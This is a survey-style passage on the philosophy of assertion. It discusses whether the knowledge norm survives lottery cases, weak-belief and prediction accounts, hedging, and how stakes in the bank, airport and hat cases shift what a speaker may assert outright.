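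Greenberg's account covers only sincere assertions, which he considers an advantage. Suppose someone is pressing you to hand over your ticket, and you say "My ticket didn't win" to get rid of him. Greenberg thinks it would be out of place to tell you that you shouldn't have said it if you didn't know it. He seems right that this is an odd way to criticize a lie. But the man could answer "You don't know that," and if this denies that you had the authority to say it, as Williamson thinks, then insincere assertions aren't exempt from the knowledge norm.

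Low-stakes cases raise a more serious difficulty. Greenberg says that asserting a lottery proposition is careless or negligent. But whether an act is negligent normally depends on how much harm it might do, and Williamson's friend runs only a minute risk of giving someone a false belief about something she hardly cares about. People often act reasonably on less than knowledge. In Hill and Schechter's example, Jane relies on a weather forecast to plan a day at the beach, and nobody thinks she reasoned badly if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Greenberg allows that it might be acceptable to act on the belief that a ticket has lost, by selling it for a decent price, but wrong to assert that it has lost. He says that there is more to gain from the sale than from the assertion. But there is also almost nothing to lose by making the assertion, so if it is still wrong, it is hard to see how a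 rule about action in general could explain why.

### Which explanations fit as well as the knowledge norm?

Kvanvig's norm, Willard-Kyle's and the certainty norm all forbid "It lost" in every conversation where the knowledge norm does, including the one between the colleagues who share a ticket. So does Douven's, given his principle about rational belief. But all of them, like the knowledge norm, need the premise that nobody can know from the odds that a ticket has lost, or something very close to it. To decide between these norms, we would have to look beyond the lottery to the foam that looks like snow, the grieving paediatrician, or sentences about certainty. Hinchman's account also gives the right result for the ticket if he can explain why newspapers inform people and odds don't. Greenberg's does too if knowledge is his standard for action, but he has to explain why such a harmless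 remark is careless.

The explanations from Weiner, Lackey, and Hill and Schechter don't need to assume that the ticket-holder lacks knowledge. They fit low-stakes cases less well, because they must either explain what is wrong with saying "It lost" when the speaker misleads nobody and nothing depends on it, or deny that anything is wrong. If people do properly say this without hedging, that supports these explanations and counts against every rule that forbids the assertion in all conversations.

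## Can lottery propositions sometimes be asserted outright?

People do seem to say flatly that someone won't win a lottery, often without anyone minding. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, describe Miriam, who has bought one ticket in a fair lottery of 2,000 at her workplace. When Lucy asks whether she is going to start saving for retirement this year, Miriam says no, because she has entered the lottery instead. "That's nuts," Lucy replies. "You're not going to win the lottery!" Lucy's remark seems perfectly reasonable, even though she has only the odds to go on and Miriam's chance of winning is 10,000 times as great as it would be in DeRose's lottery.

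Other speakers in their examples say things that are much less probable. In the same lottery, Claire holds 500 tickets and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. When Lucy asks who Jill thinks will win, Jill answers, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!" Jill has a one in four chance of being right. Someone organising a gala has 98 acceptances, and each guest independently has a 1 per cent chance of staying away. The chance that all 98 will come is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37 per cent, but when asked how many guests there will be, the organiser can simply say "Ninety-eight." After the polls close in an election but before anyone counts the votes, a person who follows politics can say "Joe won."

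Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that speakers may assert things they don't know, and sometimes even things that are probably false. Readers who reject the remark about Claire can still accept the one to Miriam, which is enough to refute the knowledge norm if Lucy doesn't know that Miriam will lose. Some philosophers, including DeRose in his later work, think that people can know lottery propositions in some conversations. To avoid this objection, Mandelkern and Dorst describe a game show. The host asks a contestant when the Seven Years' War started, and she says she knows only that it was in the 1700s. He tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) She plainly doesn't know this, because she has just said so, but Mandelkern and Dorst think her answer is fine.

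Benton defends the knowledge norm in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, but grants that some people don't find lottery assertions clearly improper, including Turri, who also accepts the norm. Benton therefore no longer relies much on the lottery judgement, and considers it weaker evidence than challenges, hedges and sentences such as "It's raining but I don't know it is".

### A norm of weak belief

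Mandelkern and Dorst propose the norm that one should say the strongest thing one believes about the question under discussion. Assertion therefore requires belief, but in their view belief doesn't require much, because by "believe" they mean what people ordinarily mean by "think", and Jill can truly say that she thinks Claire will win. They take this view of belief from Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), who pointed out that it sounds incoherent to say "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win". The sentence is fine with "know" in place of "think". But Hawthorne and his colleagues held that assertion requires more than belief, and Mandelkern and Dorst disagree.

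On their account, which follows Ben Holguín, a person's beliefs about a question are whatever her best guess entails. A good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. "Someone will win" is certain but uninformative, while "Claire will win" answers the question but might be wrong. The acceptable level of risk depends on how cautious the people in the conversation are. They name Graham Oppy's *Norms of Assertion* (2007) as the most important precedent for their view. Oppy also used predictions and lotteries to argue that the norm of assertion is belief, which he took to be weaker than knowledge or certainty. He did not argue, however, that people may assert things that are probably false.

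This lets them explain why lottery assertions sometimes sound wrong. In a cautious conversation, people care so much about accuracy that they should say only what they are certain of. A witness under oath, for example, shouldn't just say whatever she thinks. Mandelkern and Dorst suspect that philosophers have believed in strong norms of assertion because they have concentrated on cautious conversations.

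Williamson's friend is harder to explain in this way, because nobody in that conversation has much reason to be cautious. "It lost" answers the question of whether the ticket won as fully as "It won" would, and is vastly more probable. The account can rule out "It lost" only if a minute risk of error outweighs the value of having an answer. But anyone that cautious should also refuse to say that the Bulls won, since the newspaper is more likely to be wrong than "It lost" is. The required caution might vary between questions, but then we need to know why it rises for the ticket and not for the basketball.

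Mandelkern and Dorst allow that two equally confident people can differ in what they may say, if one has formed a belief and the other has suspended judgement. Perhaps the ticket-holder hasn't made up her mind. But on this account, anyone who had made up her mind from the odds could properly say "It lost", whereas Williamson objects that the friend's grounds are inadequate, however settled his opinion.

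### "How do you know?" when nobody claims to know

Williamson and Turri argued for the knowledge norm partly on the grounds that hearers can ask "How do you know?" Mandelkern and Dorst reply that this question isn't always appropriate. Suppose Liam's friend John is bringing dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that it will be Indian food. Mark asks what John will bring, and Liam says he doesn't know. Mark then asks what he thinks, and Liam says, "He'll get Indian." It would be absurd for Mark to ask how he knows. In other conversations the question is natural, and Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that hearers use it to negotiate the local standard, by showing that they expect people in this conversation to say only what they know.

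They also compare three responses to Liam's assertion. "Do you know that?" and "Are you sure?" are ordinary questions, but "Do you think that?" sounds aggressive or redundant. This makes sense if assertion requires belief but not knowledge, because only the third question asks whether Liam has broken the rule. A defender of the knowledge norm could answer that a speaker who doesn't believe what she says is usually lying, and that lying is a worse accusation than ignorance. So the contrast doesn't clearly favour either side.

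"It lost, but I don't know that it did" looks like a bigger problem for a weak norm, because it sounds bad even when each half would be fine by itself. Mandelkern and Dorst think such sentences are a problem for the knowledge norm too. A contestant can say that she doesn't know when the war started, and she can say that it started in 1760, but she can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". If the only thing wrong with this sentence were that she asserts something she doesn't know, "The war started in 1760" should sound just as bad. They add that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" also sounds bad, though nobody thinks speakers must be willing to bet their lives on everything they say.

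They tentatively suggest that a speaker must act as if she is absolutely certain of what she asserts, but only while she is asserting it. The contestant can therefore say "The war started in 1760" and then add in a separate sentence that this is just her best guess. They compare assertions to orders. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd in a similar way, although people may give orders without knowing that anyone will obey.

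Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they can't explain why such a rule exists. The rule also brings them close to a weaker view related to the knowledge norm, that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert. If asserting something always involves a show of certainty, a hearer who doesn't realise that the speaker is guessing will naturally suppose that she has strong evidence. Someone could accept this and still deny that speakers must have strong evidence for what they assert.

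### Predictions and guesses

Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that Lucy, Jill and the contestant aren't making flat-out assertions. Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, argue that predicting is a separate speech act with a less demanding norm. If someone asks who you predict will win a close election and you say "Obama will win", you are normally only predicting it. You don't represent yourself as knowing it, and "How do you know?" would be out of place.

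Their norm is that one may predict something if and only if one properly expects it, which requires evidence that makes it more likely than not. Lucy's remark easily meets this requirement, and so does Liam's, at 55 per cent. Jill's doesn't, but Benton and Turri discuss a similar case, in which people predict the winner of a basketball tournament with more than 64 teams, though perhaps no team has a better than even chance. They suggest that the standard for a proper expectation then shifts, so that one may properly expect whichever result is most likely. It is unclear, however, whether people who name a winner are still predicting or just guessing.

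Predictions needn't be about the future. When a game is over but nobody present has heard the result, someone can still ask, "Whom do you predict won?" Benton and Turri also imagine two fans who have forgotten whether a match took place yesterday or starts in two hours. One of them says, "My prediction: Vancouver wins," and he seems to be predicting the same thing either way. Benton and Turri can therefore treat "Joe won", said before anyone has counted the votes, as a prediction.

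Mandelkern and Dorst don't mind dividing speech acts up in this way, and Turri has separately proposed that one sentence can be used for speech acts with different requirements. But Mandelkern and Dorst object that we need a way to recognise assertions without first deciding which norm applies. If we call something an assertion only when it requires knowledge, the knowledge norm becomes true by definition. The "How do you know?" test doesn't fully answer them. The question's aptness is part of the evidence for the norm, so it would be unfair to exclude every remark to which the question doesn't apply. They also point out that even the contestant's guess can't be followed in the same sentence by "but I don't know", so guesses share one of the features used to argue for a strong norm of assertion.

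### Unspoken hedges

Mandelkern and Dorst argue that remarks like Lucy's "You're not going to win" don't contain a silent "I think" or "probably". "I think that Joe will win, but I don't know" is fine, but "Joe will win, but I don't know" isn't, even as an answer to "Who do you think will win?" If someone asks "What does Mark think will happen in the race?", the reply "Joe will win" can't mean that Mark thinks Joe will win. So it would be strange if the same reply could mean "I think Joe will win" when the question is about what the speaker thinks.

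However, a hedge can work without a missing word. According to van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, a hedge changes how forcefully a speaker makes a claim but not the claim itself. They suggest that "Who will win the race, do you think?" already hedges the answer, so the person answering would have to say "I know it will be Secretariat" to restore the usual force. This account avoids the objection about Mark because it adds nothing to the meaning of "Joe will win". But it doesn't explain why Marta, who has just been asked what she thinks, still can't answer "Joe will win, but I don't know". It also doesn't apply to Lucy, because nobody asked for her opinion.

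### Breaking a rule that nobody enforces

Lucy might be making a flat-out assertion and breaking the knowledge norm, but in a way nobody cares about. Adam Leite has developed an account of unenforced norms along these lines. It would explain why Miriam could retort "You don't know that!" and have a point, even if she sounded pedantic.

Mandelkern and Dorst object that defenders of the knowledge norm appeal to what speakers ordinarily say, so they can't dismiss such remarks whenever they count against it. They don't think Miriam's retort shows much, because people can challenge almost any assertion. If someone says that her car is parked round the block, a hearer can ask whether a thief might have taken it. Lucy can also reply by admitting that she doesn't know and repeating that Miriam isn't going to win. In Benton's example, by contrast, someone says that it is raining, admits when asked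 that she doesn't know this, and then adds "Still, it's raining", which baffles the hearer. It is unclear why Lucy can do this and the other speaker can't. Perhaps everyone understands how good Lucy's evidence is, but nobody can tell what evidence the other speaker has.

Benton also warns that a speaker may have broken a rule even if nobody would blame her. He describes experiments by Turri and Peter Blouw in which people read about someone who broke a rule unintentionally. Almost everyone said that the person wasn't to blame, and about half also denied that the person had broken a rule. When asked instead whether the person had *unintentionally* broken it, people said yes. These results are a good reason to be careful with people's judgements about reasonable mistakes, but they are less relevant to Lucy, who knows that her only evidence is the odds.

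Another possibility is that the norm doesn't apply to her. Willard-Kyle's norm requires speakers to be in a position to know what they assert, but he treats it as a default that some contexts can modify. He thinks a simple default is useful because hearers wouldn't know how far to trust testimony if some speakers aimed to say what was probable and others what was certain. On this view, Lucy and the contestant are speaking in contexts where everyone can see that the default doesn't apply. Since Mandelkern and Dorst also let standards vary between conversations, the remaining disagreement is about what hearers may expect when the context doesn't make the standard clear.

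### "You won't win" in three conversations

Suppose a speaker tells a friend who is buying a lottery ticket, "You won't win." She knows only that the ticket has one chance in ten million of winning. Her remark sounds natural, and it could be a properly weak assertion, a prediction, a hedged assertion or a harmless breach of the knowledge norm.

If the friend wins, he could say, "You told me I wouldn't win, and you were wrong." On one of these readings, "You won't win" meant "You probably won't win", so she could reply that she had been right, because winning was improbable. That reply would sound like an excuse. So she seems to have said that he wouldn't win, although she may have said it with less than the usual force. This doesn't count against her having made a prediction, since predictions can also turn out wrong.

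We could test whether "You won't win" is a prediction by comparing it, said before the draw, with "You didn't win", said afterwards by someone who still knows only the odds. The draw hasn't happened yet in either of the lottery conversations that Mandelkern and Dorst describe, but it has in DeRose's and Williamson's examples. If Lucy had said "You didn't win the lottery!" on the evening after the draw, Miriam might well have thought that Lucy had seen the result. If the past-tense remark sounds worse than the future-tense one until somebody asks for a prediction, that would support Benton and Turri. If it sounds just as good without that request, that would support a weak norm.

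Researchers could also ask people whether the speaker broke a rule that nobody minded her breaking, so that they could say yes without blaming her. If people still said she had broken no rule, it would be harder to argue that she had violated an unenforced norm.

In the second conversation, the draw took place last night, and the friend is about to throw his ticket away without checking it. He asks whether he should look up the number first, and the speaker says "You won't win" (or, more naturally, "You won't have won"). Her evidence is the same as before, but this is a much worse thing to say, because checking would take a few seconds and he may throw away a fortune if he relies on her. Mandelkern and Dorst can say that accuracy matters more in this conversation. Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that the remark was improper all along, and that the friend now has a reason to object.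 If the earlier remark was just a prediction, this one isn't, or at least the friend needs something better than a prediction. So we can't tell which reading is right from the difference between the two conversations.

In the third conversation, the friend asks "Has the draw been announced?" and the speaker replies "You won't win." This sounds odd for another reason, which is that she hasn't answered his question. Under the norm Mandelkern and Dorst propose, she should say what she believes about the question under discussion, and whether he will win is a different question. He may take her to mean "No, and don't get your hopes up." Or he may think she has heard something. Then he will naturally ask how she knows, and will feel misled if she says she was going by the odds. The conventions of conversation that Weiner relies on could explain this, so it doesn't by itself support a knowledge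 norm.

### Why "I believe it lost" says less

If someone says that a ticket lost, then switches to "I believe it lost" when challenged, she seems to be backing down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as retreating from an outright assertion to a weaker claim. If assertion requires only belief, it is puzzling that adding "I believe" weakens the claim.

Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle develop the argument from hedging in detail. If someone asks what a talk was about, "It was about population ethics, I believe" is a weaker answer than "It was about population ethics". A speaker who adds "I believe" still commits herself to believing what she says. If people should believe only what they know, she also commits herself to knowing it. But according to the knowledge norm, she would have made that same commitment without adding "I believe", so the hedge wouldn't weaken her answer.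 Since it does, they conclude that belief doesn't require knowledge, even if assertion does.

They think the same reasoning refutes any view on which belief and assertion have the same norm. This includes the view that both require rational credibility, and would also include Mandelkern and Dorst's view that both are weak. The argument doesn't depend on how often people hedge with "believe". In one corpus of spoken American English, "I believe" made up only 2.1 per cent of such hedges, compared with 68 per cent for "I think" and 28.6 per cent for "I guess".

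Mandelkern and Dorst reply that someone who says "I think it lost" could have said "I know it lost", so her choice of the weaker verb suggests that she doesn't know. "It lost" carries no such suggestion, so the hedged answer would sound weaker even if both answers required the same thing of the speaker. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle respond that the answer still sounds hedged when the suggestion is gone. They take "at least" in "The talk was about population ethics, or so I think, at least" to leave open whether the speaker knows. But this example is weaker than they suggest, because "at least" at the end of a sentence often expresses a reservation, as in "That's what I heard, at least", and so may be adding doubt instead of removing it.

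Some philosophers who want the same norm for belief and assertion say that "I believe" means something different when used as a hedge. Adler and Michael Huemer, for instance, take it to express high confidence that falls short of full belief. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that if Anna says "The talk was about population ethics, I believe", someone else can later list this among the things Anna believes without seeming to use the word in another sense. Even so, people may have a stronger kind of belief for which "believe" isn't the usual word. Clarke notes in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that the weakness of "believe" and "think" doesn't by itself show that strong belief is only a philosopher's notion. If strong belief is an ordinary attitude, assertion could require it even though Jill merely thinks that Claire will win.

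Lauffer (2024), in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, accepts that "believe" has one meaning and still defends a knowledge norm for both belief and assertion. He does this by denying that knowledge is always enough for assertion. He compares knowledge to a colour: just as something can be blue by being teal or navy, a person can know something by seeing it, hearing about it or inferring it, and with more or less certainty. Any of these kinds of knowledge is enough for proper belief, but a conversation may require a particular kind before the person can assert it. Someone who has hated every tomato drink she has tried may know that Bloody Marys are disgusting without ever having tasted one, but then she can't properly answer "How do Bloody Marys taste?" with "They're disgusting." On this view, "I believe" signals that the speaker lacks the kind of knowledge the conversation requires, although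 she may still know it in another way.

Lauffer also has to explain why people seem free to believe things that are probably false. In a race where three horses have chances of 45, 28 and 27 per cent, it sounds fine to say "I believe horse A will win", though it will probably lose. Lauffer suggests that people compare horse A with each rival separately and forget to add the rivals' chances together. They are wrong to believe that it will win, but the mistake is understandable, so we don't blame them. In support, he notes that "Horse A will probably lose but I believe horse A will win" sounds odd. The same explanation could apply to Jill, who may compare Claire's 500 tickets with each colleague's one ticket and overlook the other 1,500.

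Lauffer defers a full discussion of lotteries, but he is sympathetic to the view that the ticket-holder knows she has lost and can't assert it because she has the wrong kind of knowledge. Presumably her hearers expect her to have learned the result of the draw, much as they expect someone who describes a drink to have tasted it. This would explain why she can say "I believe it lost" but not "It lost". The view would also have to allow her to say "I believe it lost, but I don't know that it did", which sounds fine. Lauffer holds that "I know" normally refers to whichever kind of knowledge is most salient in the conversation, so he could say that she is correctly denying that she has heard the result, even though she knows from the odds that she has lost.

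## How do stakes change what a speaker may assert outright?

Speakers usually need better evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. But high stakes can't be the whole explanation of the lottery case, because "It lost" seems wrong to many people whether the ticket may be worth millions or is worth nothing.

### The bank and the airport

DeRose published the bank cases in 1992. McGrath, in *Contextualism and Intellectualism*, calls them the best known pair of cases in which only the stakes are supposed to matter. DeRose and his wife are driving home on a Friday afternoon with pay to deposit, but the queues at the bank are long, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. In the first case, it doesn't much matter when they deposit the money. When his wife says that lots of banks close on Saturdays, he answers that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two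 weeks ago. He adds, "It's open until noon."

In the second case, they have just written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless they deposit their pay before Monday. His wife reminds him of this, says that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows that the bank will be open tomorrow. He is as confident as before, but he replies, "Well, no. I'd better go in and make sure." Both answers seem right, although he has the same evidence in each case.

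In Stewart Cohen's airport case (1999), Mary and John are at Los Angeles airport, considering a flight to New York, and they have to meet an important business contact at the airport in Chicago. They overhear somebody ask a passenger called Smith whether he knows if the flight stops in Chicago. Smith looks at the itinerary from his travel agent and says he knows it does. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint, or that the airline could have changed the schedule at the last minute. She and John agree that Smith doesn't really know, and they go to ask the airline's agent. Cohen adds that if somebody's life depended on it, they might not accept the agent's word either, and might insist on asking the pilot.

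DeRose and Cohen use these cases to argue that the standards for "know" shift, but the standards for plain statements seem to shift too. In the first bank case, DeRose says flatly that the bank is open until noon, and nobody would object. If he said the same thing in the second case and drove home, his wife could fairly complain that one visit two weeks ago wasn't enough evidence. He could still say "It was open two weeks ago" or "It's probably open." Similarly, Smith can tell a curious passenger "It stops in Chicago", but if Mary explained why she was asking, he would do better to say "It does according to my itinerary."

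Stone, in *Contextualism and Warranted Assertion*, agrees about plain statements, although he argues against contextualism and thinks the bank and airport cases show nothing about "know". He adapts an example from J. L. Austin, who remarked that a hat in the hall can often prove that its owner is in, but not in a court of law. A visitor telephones the philosophy department to ask whether his friend Professor Jones is there. The secretary's only evidence is Jones's hat. If the visitor is a short walk away on a lovely day, she can say "Yes, he's in. His hat is in the hall." If he tells her that he would have to walk barefoot through the snow, she should say that Jones is probably in.

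Stone doesn't think the secretary knows Jones is in, even on the lovely day, because Jones might have forgotten his hat. If he is right, she may properly assert something she doesn't know, which the knowledge norm forbids. Someone who accepts the norm must say that she does know, or that her answer was slightly improper all along. But everyone can agree that the snow makes the flat-out answer worse.

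The secretary's reason to hedge is at least partly about her evidence, though one might object that her evidence is good enough in either case and that she should hedge only out of kindness to a man with no shoes. McGrath's test for assertability is whether the speaker needs a stronger epistemic position. If the secretary had heard Jones talking in his office, she could say flatly that he was in, however deep the snow. She could also say so on her current evidence if the weather were better.

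McGrath also argues that anyone who accepts what both speakers in the bank cases say about knowledge must accept that assertability shifts. He assumes that when the stakes are low, DeRose may assert that the bank will be open if he can truly say that he knows it will, and that when the stakes are high, DeRose may assert this only if he can truly say that he knows it. Suppose DeRose speaks truly when he says "I know" in the low-stakes case and when he says that he doesn't know in the high-stakes case. Then he may assert "The bank will be open" in the low-stakes case but not in the high-stakes case, though his evidence is equally good in both. Many invariantists think that one of his remarks about knowledge is false, so this argument won't persuade them. They still have to decide what to say about the hat case, since the secretary needn't mention knowledge at all.

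### Do the speakers mean the same thing in both cases?

Stone objects that the bank cases depend on an ambiguity. "The bank is open on Saturdays" can mean that the bank keeps regular Saturday hours or that it will be open tomorrow. A bank with regular Saturday hours might close tomorrow because of a burst water main, and a bank without them might open tomorrow for a special event. Stone thinks that in both cases DeRose knows the regular hours but doesn't know that the bank will be open tomorrow. DeRose claims to know the regular hours when little is at stake and admits that he doesn't know about tomorrow when the cheque might bounce, so both remarks are true by a single standard. Barz, in *A remark on the bank cases*, likewise argues that such cases are ambiguous about which proposition the person knows, and that once we notice this, the cases don't show that knowledge depends on anything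 but evidence.

The objection works better against some versions of the case than others. In the 1992 version, DeRose's wife says that the bank may not be open tomorrow, and he answers "I know it'll be open", so it takes some effort to hear him as talking only about regular hours. We can also avoid the ambiguity by having him say "It will be open tomorrow" in both cases, without mentioning knowledge. This sounds fine in the first case and rash in the second. The claim that Jones is in his office has no similar ambiguity, and Stone himself thinks the secretary should hedge when the snow is deep.

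Stone finds the airport case unconvincing for other reasons. Travel agents make plenty of mistakes and airlines often change their schedules, so he thinks Smith plainly doesn't know, whoever is asking. Cohen had anticipated this objection and replied that people constantly ascribe knowledge on the basis of things like itineraries, so if Smith doesn't know, much of what people say about knowledge is false. Stone answers that "Do you know?" is often just a request for useful information. If a student asks her teacher whether he knows the year Boethius was born, "The sources I've read say 480" is a good answer. If a tyrant threatened to kill the teacher's children for a wrong answer, the teacher would admit that he didn't know and look it up. Stone thinks this admission would have been just as true when the student asked.

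Stone also imagines a case in which Smith has better evidence, having just checked at the gate that the flight is scheduled to stop in Chicago. Someone with a great deal at stake might still check again. But Stone thinks this person would be reserving judgement about whether Smith knew, and would say, once the agent confirmed the stop, that Smith had known all along.

These replies may save a fixed standard for "know", but Stone can't use them to save a fixed standard for assertion. Although he can say that the teacher never knew Boethius's date, he can't say that "He was born in 480" was never assertable, because he grants that the standard for flat-out assertion depends on what the hearer has at stake.

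### A threshold that moves with the stakes

The simplest explanation of the shift is that speakers should weigh the risk of being wrong against the benefit of being relied on. Suppose that a hearer who relies on a true assertion gains *g*, that one who relies on a false assertion loses *L*, and that a hearer who gets no assertion gains and loses nothing. If the assertion has probability *p*, the hearer's expected benefit is

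*pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is greater than zero when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *g*).

So a speaker who followed this rule would need a higher probability as the possible loss grew.

The rule handles the bank cases well. Suppose that DeRose's visit two weeks ago makes it 98 per cent likely that the bank will be open, and that going straight home saves half an hour in the queue. In the first case, if the bank turns out to be shut, he and his wife waste half an hour on Saturday. The loss equals the gain, so the threshold is 0.5 and he may say that the bank will be open. In the second case, suppose that a bounced cheque would be as bad as fifty hours in a queue. The loss is then 100 times the gain and the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.990, so he may not say it, even though his evidence is the same. Stone applies much the same reasoning to the second case, but to decide what it is prudent to do.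 He supposes that the bank has a 0.7 probability of opening in both cases, and says that relying on this is imprudent in the second because a mistake would be worse.

But the rule gives the wrong results when we compare a lottery ticket with a newspaper. Suppose that *L* is 1,000 times *g*, so the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The holder of one ticket in 20 million has a probability of 0.99999995 of having lost, so under the rule she may say "It lost." If the newspaper is right about 99 per cent of scores, its reader may not say "The Bulls won." Most philosophers judge that the newspaper reader may make the assertion and the ticket holder may not. The table shows the results at other stakes.

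| Loss compared with gain | Threshold | "The Bulls won" (0.99) | "It lost" (0.99999995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | allowed | allowed |
| 50 times | 0.980 | allowed | allowed |
| 1,000 times | 0.999 | forbidden | allowed |
| 20 million times | just above 0.99999995 | forbidden | forbidden |

No row in the table permits the newspaper reader's assertion but rules out the ticket-holder's, and adding rows wouldn't change that, because any threshold too high for the ticket is also too high for the newspaper. The same would be true of a more reliable newspaper, as long as its scores were still less likely to be right than the ticket was to lose.

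The rule can give the usual verdicts only if the ticket-holder has much more at stake than the reader, as she may in an ordinary lottery. Suppose the prize is $5 million, and if she relies on "It lost" she will throw the ticket away without checking it, which saves her trouble worth 20 cents to her. The possible loss is 25 million times the gain, so the threshold is about 0.99999996 and she may not say that the ticket lost. The reader has only a casual interest in basketball, so 0.99 is enough for her. A defender of the moving threshold could say that philosophers have been comparing a remark that might cost somebody a fortune with one that hardly matters.

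If this defence is right, a larger lottery with the same prize should make the assertion proper. With 40 million tickets, the probability of losing is 0.999999975, which is above the threshold, so the ticket-holder could say "It lost." DeRose and Williamson think the assertion would sound no better. This defence also predicts that the assertion should become proper if the prize is removed.

### Lotteries with nothing to win

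DeRose considers a lottery with no prize, which people hold "just for the fun of it". He finds that its players still don't seem to know that they have lost and can't flatly say so. With no prize, a player who wrongly believes that she has lost is hardly worse off than a reader who is wrong about last night's basketball. If the stakes set the threshold for assertion, it should be low enough here for players to say flatly that almost any ticket has lost.

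DeRose adds a case in which nobody cares about the outcome. You learn that in one copy of the Greater Houston White Pages, which has a huge circulation, the second "f" in the name of George T. Jefferson, III is in a different type of ink. You wouldn't bother to find out whether yours was the odd copy, even if it were easy. DeRose thinks you will still seem not to know that your copy isn't the odd one, and will seem just as ignorant as the holder of a lottery ticket that might be worth a fortune.

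He describes the phone-book case only in terms of knowledge, but we can also test the plain statement. If somebody asked "Is yours the odd copy?", a flat "No" would sound as if you had looked, and "Almost certainly not" would be the natural answer. A follower of Weiner could say that the "No" is misleading because it suggests you looked. So the case counts against the idea that the flat answer is improper because of what somebody might lose, but it doesn't refute explanations based on the conventions of conversation.

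DeRose uses the newspaper with one misprinted copy to answer the related suggestion that people take the chance of winning a lottery seriously because winning is the whole point of entering. The publishers would rather not have a misprinted copy at all, but a reader still seems not to know that her copy isn't the misprinted one.

DeRose invites readers to consider the no-prize lottery but reports no survey about it. Hill and Schechter may well disagree with him, since they think that one can properly say a ticket will lose when nobody has much to gain or lose. On their view, a lottery held for fun should be an especially good place to say "It lost", so it tests their view more directly than a lottery with a $5 million prize. Lowering the stakes is enough to let a speaker say that the bank will be open, but if DeRose's judgement is right, it isn't enough to let her say that the ticket has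 lost.

Stakes may still make a lottery assertion worse. Telling a friend "You won't win" is much worse when he is about to throw away an unchecked ticket than when he is buying one. Someone could therefore accept that stakes affect assertions about lotteries as they affect assertions about banks, but explain in some other way why "It lost" seems wrong when nothing depends on it.

### Does the lottery fit the usual pattern?

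Greenough, in *Truth-Relativism, Norm-Relativism and Assertion*, describes the pattern of judgements that theories of shifting standards are meant to explain. The pattern involves two conversations in which the speaker's epistemic position is equally strong. In the first, the stakes are low and nobody has mentioned the possibility of error. In the second, the stakes are high, or somebody has mentioned that possibility, or both. "I know that *p*" seems correct in the first conversation but not in the second, where "I don't know that *p*" seems correct instead.

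His example comes from Vogel. A man says he knows his car is parked outside. Somebody remarks that there may be car thieves in the neighbourhood, and the man replies that in that case he supposes he doesn't know it.

Greenough argues that lottery judgements don't fit this pattern and so aren't genuine evidence for shifting standards, although Vogel, David Lewis and Hawthorne treat them as such. In his example, a man says he knows that his friend John, who is very poor and hopeless with money, will never be rich. When the man hears that John has just bought a lottery ticket, he takes back his claim. Greenough points out that the man has learned something relevant, so his epistemic position has changed. He compares this with a well-known case in which Henry looks at a real barn in an area full of barn façades. A speaker who hasn't heard about the façades will say that Henry knows it is a barn,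 and will change his mind when he hears about them. The speaker's new information is enough to explain the change.

This is a good objection, but the example is easy to repair. Suppose the man knows from the start that John buys a ticket every week. He might still say that John will never be rich, just as DeRose can say that he won't be able to repay his friend this year, although he has a ticket in the lottery. If somebody then says "But he might win the lottery", the man may back down without having learned anything new. Greenough could reply that the man never knew that John would stay poor. But the man's first claim *seems* correct, which is all the pattern requires.

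Greenough thinks that nobody can know from the odds that a ticket has lost, whether the conversation is relaxed or demanding. He allows that a car owner may know that her car hasn't been stolen, even if thieves steal one car in every 10,000 in the city each day. The thieves may all be working in another neighbourhood tonight, in which case her car couldn't easily have been stolen. But a ticket-holder has strong evidence that the lottery is fair, and therefore that her ticket could easily have won.

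DeRose's no-prize lottery supports Greenough's view that the ticket is not an example of standards going up. "I know it lost" seems wrong even in the relaxed conversation, so there is no shift to explain. The judgement that it seems wrong can still be genuine, and Greenough shares it.

We can apply the same test to flat-out assertion by replacing "I know that *p*" with "*p*". The bank and hat cases fit the pattern, because the plain statement seems proper when little is at stake and improper when a lot is. If DeRose is right about the no-prize lottery, "It lost" doesn't fit. But for anyone who thinks that Lucy may tell Miriam "You're not going to win the lottery!", the lottery does fit, because a flat assertion about a ticket seems proper in their relaxed conversation.

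### Experiments on stakes and knowledge

Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, calls it a common assumption that people are less willing to say someone knows something when more is at stake. Experimental support for this assumption is mixed, and the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues ran the largest test of the bank case, with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, in 14 languages. In their story, Bob suggests depositing some money on Saturday. His wife says that the bank may be closed, and he answers that he knows it will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Participants then read that the bank will in fact be open. In half of the versions, it isn't especially important to deposit the money right away, while in the other half an important cheque depends on it.

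About 78 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about whether the deposit was important, which left 3,530 people. Of these, 85 per cent said that Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true when the stakes were low, and 82 per cent when they were high. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. To discourage people from taking Bob's point of view, the researchers also asked them to choose between saying that he knows and saying that he thinks he knows but doesn't actually know. Now only 63 per cent said that he knows when the stakes were low, and 58 per cent when they were high, again a tiny difference. When people judged whether Bob's statement was true, stakes made a significant difference only in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan. When they chose between the two descriptions, stakes did so only in Germany and the United States.

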